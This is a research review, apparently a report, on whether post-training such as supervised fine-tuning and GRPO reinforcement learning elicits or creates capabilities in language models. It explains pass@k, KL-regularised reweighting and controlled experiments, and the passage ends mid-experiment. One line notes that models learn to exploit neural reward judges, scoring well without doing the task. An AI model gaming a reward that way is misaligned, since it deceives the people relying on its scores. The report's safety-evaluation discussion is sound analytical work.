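# Does post-training elicit or create strategic capabilities in language models?

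## Post-training, strategic capability and how the two are measured

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, which is called pretraining and produces a base model. They then train it further with example answers and rewards until it follows instructions and works through problems. All of this later training is called post-training. Post-trained models do much better than their base models on many tests, and researchers disagree about why. Post-training may bring out abilities that the base model already had but rarely showed, or it may add abilities that the base model lacked.

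*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) uses "elicitation" for bringing out an existing ability and "creation" for adding a new one. It distinguishes them by the model's "accessible support", which is what the model can produce in practice within a finite number of attempts. This report is about strategic ability, which means choosing well when the result depends on what others choose, as in chess, an auction or a negotiation.

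The answer affects when evaluators need to test for dangerous abilities, because models are often trained further after a test, whether by the developer or by someone who has obtained the weights. If post-training only elicits abilities, a thorough test of the base model can warn of what later training will bring out. If it creates them, a clean result on the base model doesn't rule out dangerous abilities later, and evaluators have to test again after each round of training. Developers' published plans can lack detail on this point. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 25% for describing how it factors post-training enhancements into its capability assessments. The usual tests of base models may not help much either. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) points out that they mostly measure stored knowledge or skill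 at predicting text, and that a knowledgeable model may still adapt poorly to later training.

### The stages of training

Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that it better predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). The training text includes chess games, accounts of negotiations and textbooks on game theory, so the resulting base model has been trained on a great deal of strategic material. But the training objective does not reward winning, so correctly predicting a blunder counts as much as correctly predicting a brilliant move.

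Many developers then add mid-training. *ReMiT* (2026) describes it as a shift from general web text towards science, code and reasoning data, while the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, falls quickly. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically longer than fine-tuning and shorter than pretraining, and notes that the data often include text formatted as instructions and answers. This complicates comparisons of models before and after post-training, because a model released as a base model may have seen many worked solutions in mid-training. A later gain may then look like elicitation only because the model had already learned the capability at that stage.

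Next, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers, which may come from people, a stronger model or a search program. Li and Liu stress that the source of the examples matters more than the method, because examples from a stronger model can contain behaviour that the base model rarely or never produces.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training makes rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answers. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek compared the model's final answers in mathematics with known solutions and ran its code against test cases. DeepSeek also gave a second reward, of equal weight, for answers in the required format. It did not use another neural network to judge reasoning tasks because models learn to exploit such judges, scoring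 well without doing the task.

### How GRPO works

The method behind that work is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, needs a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an answer should score. GRPO drops the second network and compares several answers to the same question. Each answer gets an "advantage":

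advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Training then raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. To keep the changes small, it caps the effect of any single update and penalises the model for diverging from a reference copy.

Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a question, the number DeepSeek used, and four are right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one answer is right, its advantage rises to about +3.9, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the group about how to solve the question. *OR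 Else* (2026) states more generally that the quality of the signal depends on the group's size and on how varied the rewards are.

This is one reason to expect RL to elicit existing capabilities. If a model solves a question once in a thousand attempts, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts will contain a success. However, practice on easier questions may raise the model's odds on harder ones, which also provide a training signal once the model starts to solve them. Much of the dispute is about how far this process can extend a model's capabilities.

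*DeepSeek-R1* shows how large the gains can be. DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to a base model, without SFT, to produce R1-Zero. Average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers also grew much longer and came to include checking and backtracking. But this rise in single-attempt accuracy is compatible with both elicitation and creation, because the base model already solved some of the problems and the figures do not show how many more it would have solved with repeated attempts.

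### One attempt or many

Researchers usually look for hidden ability by giving a model more than one attempt at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used it to test Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 hand-written problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100. On one of the paper's example problems, Codex had a 0.005 probability of success per attempt, so 100 attempts would produce at least one solution about 39% of the time.

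Counting successes in exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate, so Chen and colleagues drew a larger number of answers, n, and counted the c correct ones. The chance that a random k of those n include at least one correct answer is

1 − C(n−c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Averaging this over all the problems gives pass@k.

Two models can rank in one order on pass@1, the share of problems solved in a single attempt, and in the opposite order on pass@100, the share solved at least once in 100 attempts. If a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@100 is above 99%. If post-training then left it able to solve 60% of the problems every time and the other 40% never, pass@1 would rise to 60% because the model had become far more reliable on those problems, but pass@100 would fall to 60% because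 it could no longer solve the rest in any number of attempts.

*DeepSeekMath* showed an early hint of this pattern. After RL, the model did better when judged on the most common of its K answers, but pass@K did not improve. The researchers concluded that RL had made correct answers more prominent without adding fundamental ability. However, they compared it with a model that had already been through SFT, and later experiments cast doubt on how general the result is.

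Smaller GPT models without Codex's extra training on code, at around 2.7 billion parameters, scored near zero with either one attempt or 100. Within a budget of 100 attempts, the extra training therefore counts as creating the capability rather than eliciting it. However, that training used 100 billion tokens of code, which is closer in scale to mid-training than to ordinary fine-tuning.

Pass@k can count lucky guesses as correct when answers are short and k is large, so Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, recommends checking the reasoning in a sample of the successes. Scores also depend on how random the sampling is. Chen and colleagues found that more randomness helps when k is large, so comparing models at one fixed setting can favour one of them.

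Both problems get worse in games. A player with three legal moves will find the best one within a few random tries, so a test of strategy has to score whole games or many decisions together. Pass@k also assumes there is a way to pick out the correct answer afterwards, but a negotiator who makes 99 bad offers before a good one has usually lost the deal.

### Strategic capability in a single game

Strategic ability involves choosing well when the best choice depends on what others do. In one well-known contest, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. If the others average 60, the target is 40, and if they average 30, it is 20. A player's best response is the choice that gives the highest payoff, given what the other players do.

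A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. This contest has exactly one, in which everybody names 0. Whenever the highest number named is above 0, two-thirds of the average is below that number, so a player who named it would improve their chances by going lower.

Real players rarely go that far. Level-k reasoning, a model of limited foresight, describes them better. A level-0 player chooses without thinking about the others, and researchers usually assume that such choices average 50. A level-1 player best-responds to that average with about 33, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1 with about 22, and higher levels choose about 15, 10 and so on towards 0.

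Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran the contest with groups of 15 to 18 people for a prize of about $13. First guesses averaged 36.73, and nobody chose 0. Almost half of the guesses were near the level-1 or level-2 number, and at most a tenth showed three or more steps of reasoning. Guesses fell over four rounds, but the most common depth of reasoning did not increase. The players seemed to be adjusting to the previous result.

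Two-thirds of 36.73 is about 24.5, so anyone who guessed the equilibrium, 0, would have lost. A language model that answers 0 may have reasoned its way there, or it may be repeating a textbook, since the contest is a standard classroom example. In either case, the answer doesn't show that the model can predict its opponents. Closeness to equilibrium and success against actual players are separate measures, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

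### Capability and propensity

A model may also play badly because it is not inclined to play well. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes what a system can do (capability) from what it tends to do (propensity). *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition that makes a similar distinction, under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried".

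*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure propensity separately from capability. In its model, the chance of success rises steadily with capability, but a propensity can be too weak or too strong, and success is likely only within a band. In the paper's example, a system that prefers red has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, it takes a strong preference. The sums are easy to compare in both cases. The researchers also used prompts to push six families of models towards different tendencies. Propensities estimated on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either did alone.

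In strategic tasks, it is easy to confuse a model's ability with its inclination. A model that offers half the money in a bargaining game may be unable to foresee that its opponent would accept less, or it may foresee this and still offer half because post-training has made it prefer equal splits. Telling the model to maximise its own payoff, or asking it to predict the opponent's reply, helps separate these explanations. Without such a check, a change in scores after post-training could reflect a change in inclination rather than ability.

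### From LIMA to reasoning models

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a strong form of the elicitation view, which they called the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining" and that alignment training teaches it which format to use with people. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no RL. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than those of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in 43% of cases.

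That is impressive for 1,000 examples, but it is weak evidence about capability in general. The judges picked their preferred answers to prompts such as requests for advice, where style matters a lot. The result also shows how much a little training can do, but leaves open what a lot more might add. The hypothesis has been hard to settle partly because its terms are vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) notes that supporters have cited quite different facts (that training needs few examples, that it changes few parameters, or that good prompts alone can work). It offers a more precise version based on algorithmic information theory, which measures how short a description can be.

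The AI researcher Nathan Lambert kept the idea of elicitation but rejected the word "superficial". In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Lambert compares a base model to the chassis and engine with which a Formula 1 team starts a season. The team then improves the car greatly through aerodynamics and other changes. Lambert's example is OLMoE Instruct, an open model whose average score rose from 35 to 48 between versions, with most of the pretraining unchanged. Lambert counts mid-training among these later improvements, so the claim covers more than SFT and RL.

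The main objection Lambert considers is that post-training teaches specific skills, as when developers fine-tune on millions of mathematics problems. Lambert accepts that it can, but thinks eliciting existing abilities is far more efficient, and cites RL as the best evidence, since a few thousand problems can achieve more than millions of worked examples. The argument is suggestive, but it counts only the problems that people supply. R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million of its own answers, each with a reward attached, going by the figures in *DeepSeek-R1*. The small number of problems does not rule out the model learning something new from this much practice.

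Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering, made the question more pressing. OpenAI's o1 was an early example, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reported that DeepSeek's R1 matched it on many reasoning and mathematics tasks. R1 was the more polished successor to R1-Zero, whose answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To train R1, DeepSeek started again with thousands of conversational examples, followed by RL, SFT on a mixture of reasoning and other data, and more RL. Comparing the finished model with its base therefore cannot isolate each stage's contribution.

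Qu argues that the answer depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, RL can amplify them. If it has every component skill but cannot combine them, the obstacle is composition. If it lacks the component skills, something has to supply them first. In the guessing contest, a model of the first kind might reach 22 in one attempt out of twenty. A model of the second kind might be able to predict an average and take two-thirds of it, but never put the steps together. A model of the third kind might have no idea what other players will do.

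## Theory: what reweighting a base model can and cannot produce

Many RL methods, including GRPO, penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point. An exact formula gives the best result this kind of training could reach. This formula is the main theoretical reason for thinking that RL only "reweights" what pretraining produced.

### The reweighting formula

Take a single prompt. Let p0(y) be the probability that the base model gives the answer y, q(y) the probability that the trained model gives it, and R(y) the reward for y. Training looks for the q that maximises

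(average reward under q) − β × KL(q‖p0)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q has moved from p0. It is the average of log(q(y)/p0(y)) over answers y drawn from q, so it is zero when the two models are identical and large when q puts high probability on answers that are rare under p0. The coefficient β weights this divergence against the reward, so a smaller β lets the model move further from its base to increase the reward.

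The solution is

q(y) = p0(y) × exp(R(y)/β) ÷ Z

where Z is the sum of p0(y) × exp(R(y)/β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. If q* stands for the solution, the objective can be rearranged into β log Z − β × KL(q‖q*). The first term is the same whatever q is. KL is never negative, and it is zero only when q and q* are identical, so that is where the objective is highest.

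Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the base model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. No evidence can raise a prior of exactly zero, and a tiny prior needs very strong evidence. To see how strong, compare two answers, a and b. Z cancels, which leaves

q(a)/q(b) = p0(a)/p0(b) × exp((R(a) − R(b))/β)

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(10), or about 22,000. Halving β squares that factor.

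| Base model's chance of a right answer | After training, β = 0.1 | After training, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.6% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 69% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.002% | 33% |

With β at 0.1, an answer that starts at 1 in 10,000 becomes the usual one, while an answer that starts at 1 in a billion reaches only about 2 in 100,000. The difference comes from the penalty, which is β × ln(1/p) for a model that always gives an answer of base probability p. This is 0.92 for the 1-in-10,000 answer, slightly less than the reward of 1, and 2.07 for the 1-in-a-billion answer, more than the reward.

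However, the formula sets no fixed ceiling, because developers choose β and can replace the reference model. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) studied models from ProRL, a long RL run that periodically replaced the reference model with a newer one. If each round reached its optimum, two rounds at β = 0.1 would have the same effect as one round at 0.05, and the probability of the 1-in-a-billion answer would rise to 33%.

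The formula also treats each prompt separately. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one problem changes its answers to others and can improve or worsen them.

### What training actually samples

The formula gives the best distribution over all possible answers, but RL learns only from the answers the model samples. A group of 16 answers has a 0.16% chance of containing the 1-in-10,000 answer. On average, the first success takes 10,000 answers to that prompt, or 625 groups, and until then GRPO learns nothing from the prompt. For the 1-in-a-billion answer, the average is more than 60 million groups.

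Better use of the samples doesn't remove this limit. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) analyses a method that draws a set of answers from the base model, weights them by reward and fine-tunes on them. It proves that even perfect weights cannot recover an answer that is missing from the set. More passes over the set don't help, and drawing more samples only improves the chance that the set will include the answer.

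*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi et al., 2026) tested this by rewarding models for producing one particular film quotation. Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation in 10,000 attempts, and its rate stayed at zero after RL. Fine-tuning the same model on a mixture of quotations, 20% of which were the target, raised the rate to 42.8%, and RL then raised it to 100%.

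Other models started in between. Qwen2-7B went from 3.5% to 99.9%, Qwen3-1.7B from 0.5% to 10%, and Qwen2-1.5B from 0.3% to only 0.7%. With β at 0.1, the formula's optimum for a model starting at 0.3% is about 99%, so real training can fall far short of it. These results don't cleanly measure a threshold, because the models differ in size as well as in starting rate.

Training can also make a model worse at some problems, which the formula's optimum never does when right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) offers an explanation based on a simulation with only a few possible answers. RL first reinforces answers that are already common and may neglect a better but rarer one. As the common answers approach certainty, the updates that favour them shrink, and longer training may then start to make the rare one more likely. This is a reason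 not to judge RL by short runs. However, even rare answers keep being sampled when there are so few, which is not true of long pieces of text.

### Why "probability above zero" is the wrong test

Giving the right answer a probability above zero is too weak a test of whether a base model already has an ability. Language models compute their probabilities with softmax, a function that gives every possible token a probability above zero, so a model can produce any finite text unless the sampling rules exclude some tokens. A model that chose uniformly among 50,000 tokens would write any particular 100-token answer about once in 10^470 attempts. By this test, even an untrained model would already have every ability, and post-training could never create one.

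Wu and colleagues therefore count a question as accessible only if the model's chance of success is above a chosen threshold. If that chance is s, the probability of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^n. If s is 1 in 10,000, the model has a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts and a 63% chance in 10,000. A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as about 1%.

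*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to whole distributions of answers. Its "coverage profile" is the share of answers drawn from a target distribution to which the model gives at most 1/N of the target's probability, so a lower value means better coverage. If an expert would choose a certain plan half the time and the model would choose it once in 1,000 attempts, the ratio is 500, so the model covers the plan at N = 1,000 but not at N = 100.

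"The Coverage Principle" proves that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a checker picks the best. The paper doesn't prove the same for RL, and it describes the minimal conditions for RL as unclear. In a graph-reasoning task, the model's overall fit to the data, which is the usual measure of progress in pretraining, kept improving while its coverage sometimes got worse. A base model that predicts text better may therefore be a worse starting point for RL.

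### Accessible support and its four regimes

Li and Liu apply the same practical idea in their notion of accessible support, which accounts for limits on search and training as well as on the number of attempts. A model learning to negotiate can illustrate the four regimes they describe.

In "demonstration-covered elicitation", the behaviour is already common and the training examples cover it well. A polite counter-offer is probably an example. SFT and RL both make the behaviour more reliable, and they may give similar results.

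"Tail reweighting" applies to a behaviour that is rare but appears under repeated sampling. For example, a base model might walk away from a bad deal once in 200 attempts. RL can make this behaviour routine, and the resulting jump in scores is easy to mistake for a new ability.

"Barrier-crossing discovery" involves a chain of unlikely steps, such as conceding several small points over many rounds to win a large one. If the plan needs ten unusual moves and the model makes each with a probability of 5%, the whole plan appears about once in 10 trillion attempts. Li and Liu argue that finding such a plan requires changing how the model generates its attempts. A search program can save promising partial plans, a checker can reward useful steps, and tools can bring in outside information.

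Finally, in an "unsupported" regime, the base model assigns the behaviour zero probability and the training examples don't contain it. One example might be negotiating in a private code the model has never seen. The model can acquire such behaviour only through new information or a different learning process.

The last boundary, between the barrier-crossing and unsupported regimes, is less firm than the others. Li and Liu define the unsupported regime by a probability of exactly zero, but softmax never assigns zero, so in practice this regime is the far end of the barrier-crossing regime. They also present accessible support as a diagnostic idea and don't offer a single way to measure it.

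### Rewarding the steps

Some mathematical results support step-by-step rewards. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyses simplified language models in which training adjusts only a final linear layer. When the reward depends only on the finished answer, the number of answers the trainer must check grows roughly as 1 divided by the base model's chance of success. If the base model is no more likely to find an answer than random guessing, that number can grow exponentially with the answer's length. For example, 20 steps with 10 options each give 10^20 possible answers. If the trainer can check each step as the model takes it, the number of checks needed is closer to 20 × 10, or 200.

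For 4 of the 32 problem types in the simulation, the base model's chance of success was below 1 in a trillion. Rewarding finished answers left the success rate on those four at zero, while rewarding individual steps raised it. The theory assumes one correct answer per prompt and a perfect checker for every step. Such a checker is hard to imagine in negotiation, where the value of a concession may not be clear until the end.

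Clay and colleagues tried step rewards on a real model, using one problem from the 2025 AIME. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it in 3.9% of attempts. RL that rewarded only the final answer raised the solve rate to 10.2%. When another language model gave partial credit for five parts of the known solution, the rate rose to 92.2%. They conclude that RL can teach new behaviours if the reward is detailed and accurate enough.

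The gain is impressive, but by Li and Liu's definition it looks more like elicitation, because a model with a 3.9% success rate is almost certain to solve the problem at least once in 128 attempts. Clay and colleagues also tested a version they had trained not to give the correct answer, and its success rate was zero. Step rewards taught it to complete more partial steps, but it still never gave the right final answer. The experiment supports using step rewards to make training efficient, but leaves open how much they can help a model learn to give answers it never gives.

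### Why SFT can create and RL may only elicit

SFT and RL are more similar than they look. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu studied a setting where a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and any other answer earns 0. Once a correct answer is available in this setting, both methods raise its probability with the same kind of update. They differ in where the answer comes from. In SFT somebody supplies it, so its probability under the base model doesn't matter. In RL the model has to generate the answer first, so one that it generates once in a billion attempts affects training only that often.

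SFT on examples from outside the model can therefore create a capability, while RL that draws all its answers from the base model may only elicit one. But SFT on a model's own best answers mostly reinforces what it could already do, and RL combined with search or tools can reach answers that ordinary sampling would miss. Li and Liu argue that this makes many comparisons of SFT and RL unfair. If RL has a checker that picks out rare successes, it should be compared with SFT on answers that the same checker selected.

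Wu and colleagues compared SFT and RL using the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the same set of mathematics problems. For RL they used DAPO, a method similar to GRPO. With 256 attempts per problem, the SFT model solved at least as many problems as the base model on all six benchmarks, while the RL model solved fewer than the base model on four. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the RL model solved 40.8% with one attempt, compared with 36.0% for the SFT model. With 256 attempts, the SFT model solved 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the RL model 55.2%. These results are consistent with SFT adding solutions from outside and RL concentrating on solutions that the model already finds. But the comparison covers only one base model and one dataset, and it doesn't separate the effect of the training method from that of the extra information in the worked solutions.

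Imitation is also limited as a way to create strategic capabilities, because they have to carry over to positions and opponents that were not in the examples. Clay and colleagues' model learned to repeat a quotation, which requires only memory.

### Component skills and complete solutions

Qu proposes measuring full solutions and component skills separately before post-training begins. "Full-solution support" is the model's pass@k at the largest feasible k. "Primitive coverage" is the lowest success rate among a solution's component skills when each is tested alone. Qu uses the lowest rate because one unreliable skill can make the whole solution fail.

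Qu uses the two measures to distinguish three cases. A model is in the amplification regime if both are high, composition-limited if only primitive coverage is high, and acquisition-limited if both are low. When a model solves the full task but fails the tests of the task's parts, Qu treats this as a sign that the tests are wrong or that the model solved the task another way.

Testers can also find which part of a problem is hard for a model by giving it the first few steps of a correct solution and measuring how often it completes the rest. In a game, they could give the model a forecast of its opponent's move and see whether it then finds the best response.

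Qu tried the framework on two simple operations with five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then into 12134. Each problem required two to four operations and included both kinds. Qu taught the operations to three small models (Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B) and then trained them with GRPO, rewarding only fully correct work.

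After SFT on both operations, all three models performed each one almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. Both Qwen models still solved none after RL, because they never produced a complete solution that could be rewarded.

Gemma's success rate on single attempts rose from zero to 47.6%. Qu found that before RL began, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. A success rate of around 6 in 128,000 would produce about half a success in the 9,600 test attempts, so it is not surprising that there were none. The few successes on the training problems were probably enough to get RL started.

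A little help with combining the operations made a large difference. After SFT on 100 worked combinations, Qwen3-1.7B solved 6.4% of the problems on a single attempt, and RL raised this to 45.2%. The share it solved at least once in 64 attempts also rose, from 18.0% to 48.2%. RL therefore made existing successes more reliable and also let the model solve some problems that it had previously failed in all 64 attempts.

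The evidence for the second measurement is weaker. Some models had learned only the first operation and were then trained on 300 worked examples combining both operations. They still failed almost every isolated test of the second operation, yet RL raised their single-attempt scores from below 1% to between 17% and 40%. They had evidently learned to use the second operation within a longer solution but not alone. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that testing components improves predictions beyond those based on full-solution support alone. Real strategic skills, such as predicting an opponent, would be harder to isolate than operations on digits.

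### How games move the target

The reweighting formula assumes a fixed reward. That is reasonable in mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong whatever anyone else does. In a game, the reward for a move depends on the opponent, and in self-play the opponent is a copy of the model that is also learning.

Matching pennies is about the simplest example. Two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins if the coins are the same, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability.

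Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss is worth 0, and β is 0.1. The base model shows heads 50% of the time as the matcher and 60% of the time as the mismatcher. If the matcher is trained first, it wins 60% of the time with heads and 40% with tails, so the reward gap is 0.2. The formula multiplies the odds of heads by exp(2), or about 7.4, and the matcher now shows heads 88% of the time. Its win rate rises from 50% to 58%.

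The mismatcher then trains against this new matcher. Tails now wins 88% of the time for the mismatcher, so it moves from 40% tails to 99.9%, and the matcher's win rate falls to 12%. If the matcher trains again, it will switch to tails, and the mismatcher will then go back to heads. Each round gives the best result under the formula against the current opponent, but the players keep circling the equilibrium.

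Smaller, gradual updates can prevent this. With these numbers, the formula leaves only one pair of strategies unchanged, in which the matcher shows heads about 52% of the time and the mismatcher about 50%. Gradual updates can settle there, while full retraining overshoots. The outcome of self-play therefore depends on how training proceeds as well as on the base model's probabilities.

Playing against a perfect opponent wouldn't solve the problem either. A perfect matcher plays at random, so heads and tails each win half the time. The reward gap is zero, and the mismatcher keeps showing heads 60% of the time. A matcher who always shows heads could exploit this bias, but the mismatcher will not learn to correct it unless it meets an opponent who exploits it.

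Elicitation here can also mean correcting how often the model plays each move. The base model can easily show heads or tails, so pass@k on single moves would not reveal a problem, but it doesn't balance the two correctly. Reweighting can fix that without any new behaviour. In a longer game, a strategy has to specify what to do after every possible sequence of moves, and good sequences may be very rare. Self-play can help by producing new positions and by rewarding plans that went unrewarded against weaker opponents, but the model still has to try a plan before a reward can reinforce it. A claim about what a model can reach in a game therefore has to specify the opponent as well as the number of attempts.

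### What remains when the budget changes

Both Li and Liu's accessible support and Qu's full-solution support depend on a budget that researchers must choose. Suppose RL makes a model reliably produce an answer that the base model produces once in 10,000 attempts. A researcher who gave the base model 256 attempts would probably see no successes and call the result creation, while one who gave the same base model 100,000 attempts would almost certainly see some and call it elicitation. Qu has no principled way to set the thresholds and suggests tying them to the number of attempts available during training.

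The distinction between eliciting and creating a capability is therefore one of degree, but it is still useful if researchers report how many attempts the base model needs to match one attempt by the trained model. If it needs ten, training would have improved reliability, whereas if it needs ten billion, training would have created a new capability for almost any practical purpose, even though the base model's probability of success was never zero.

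If the model produced its first successes under ordinary sampling, RL amplified something it could already do. The training process added information if those successes came from an expert's examples, a search program or partial credit based on a known solution.

For safety testing, the relevant budget is the amount of later training a developer or attacker could do, because this training may find rare successes that a smaller test misses, as it did with Gemma.

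## Controlled experiments on mathematics and artificial tasks

Most of the evidence on whether post-training elicits or creates abilities comes from mathematics, programming and artificial puzzles. None of these tasks has an opponent, so the experiments can show whether RL gives a model new ways of solving problems, but not whether it teaches a model to predict or respond to another player. Their advantage is control. In some of them, the researchers chose everything the model had learned before post-training.

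### The case that RL adds no new abilities

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RL, giving them up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. The paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and most later work on the question responds to it.

The main comparison used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. Other researchers had trained RL versions of these models with GRPO, rewarding only correct final answers to mathematics problems. Yue and colleagues gave the base and RL models the same prompts, without worked examples, on six benchmarks ranging from primary-school word problems to the AIME.

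The RL models did better than the base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version when each had 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Tests on programming and on problems with images showed the same pattern, although most of the starting models in those tests had already had some post-training.

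Yue and colleagues also calculated the probability that the base model assigned to the RL model's answers to two AIME problems. These answers were about as probable as those the base model tended to write, which suggests that the RL model's reasoning was not unusual for the base model, though two problems are a very small sample. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, as one would expect if SFT can add solutions from outside the base model.

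To see how the effect develops, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
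| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model became four times as likely to solve a training problem at the first attempt, but the share it could solve in 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues compared six RL methods, which scored between 67.0% and 69.7% on the new problems with 256 attempts. Three of them scored slightly above the starting model's 69.1%, so the loss did not occur with every method. The evidence is firmer that none of the methods clearly extended the set of problems the model could solve.

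### Lucky guesses and narrow training

One objection is that a model can score well on pass@k by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct one about 64% of the time.

Yue and colleagues manually checked the reasoning on problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On the primary-school benchmark, the base model had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model to 23 of 25. On the AIME, the base model had done so for 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case, and the RL model for 4 of 6. The same crossover appeared in programming, where a wrong program rarely passes every test by chance.

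*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) used another language model to check the reasoning and counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. It found that base models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning, which inflates their pass@k scores. The two findings are compatible, because a base model may reach an answer many times through flawed reasoning and once through sound reasoning. But six or seven AIME problems are too few to show how much luck contributed on the hardest benchmark.

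Another objection is that the model trained for a long time on narrow material, which is weak evidence about long training on varied material. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps amount to about 29 passes over the same 2,000 problems. After step 150, single-attempt accuracy rose by 16 points on those problems but by only 3 on new ones, so the model was increasingly learning the training set. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger RL runs could overtake the base model. They found that sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 slightly improved results at large k.

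ProRL (2025), the long run with a periodically updated reference model, was the main reply from prolonged training. Its developers argued that it made some problems solvable that the base model couldn't solve even with extensive sampling. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the gains were on tasks where the base model was weak, notably two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. It adds that such evidence often comes from large, mixed training sets, which makes it hard to tell what caused an improvement. People outside the developer also can't know what such a base model saw in pretraining. The experiments below use artificial tasks to get around one or both of these problems.

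### Teaching a model to combine functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented a task that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could not have seen before. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One function removes adjacent repeats, so "letter" becomes "leter". Another reverses the string, so applying it to "leter" gives "retel".

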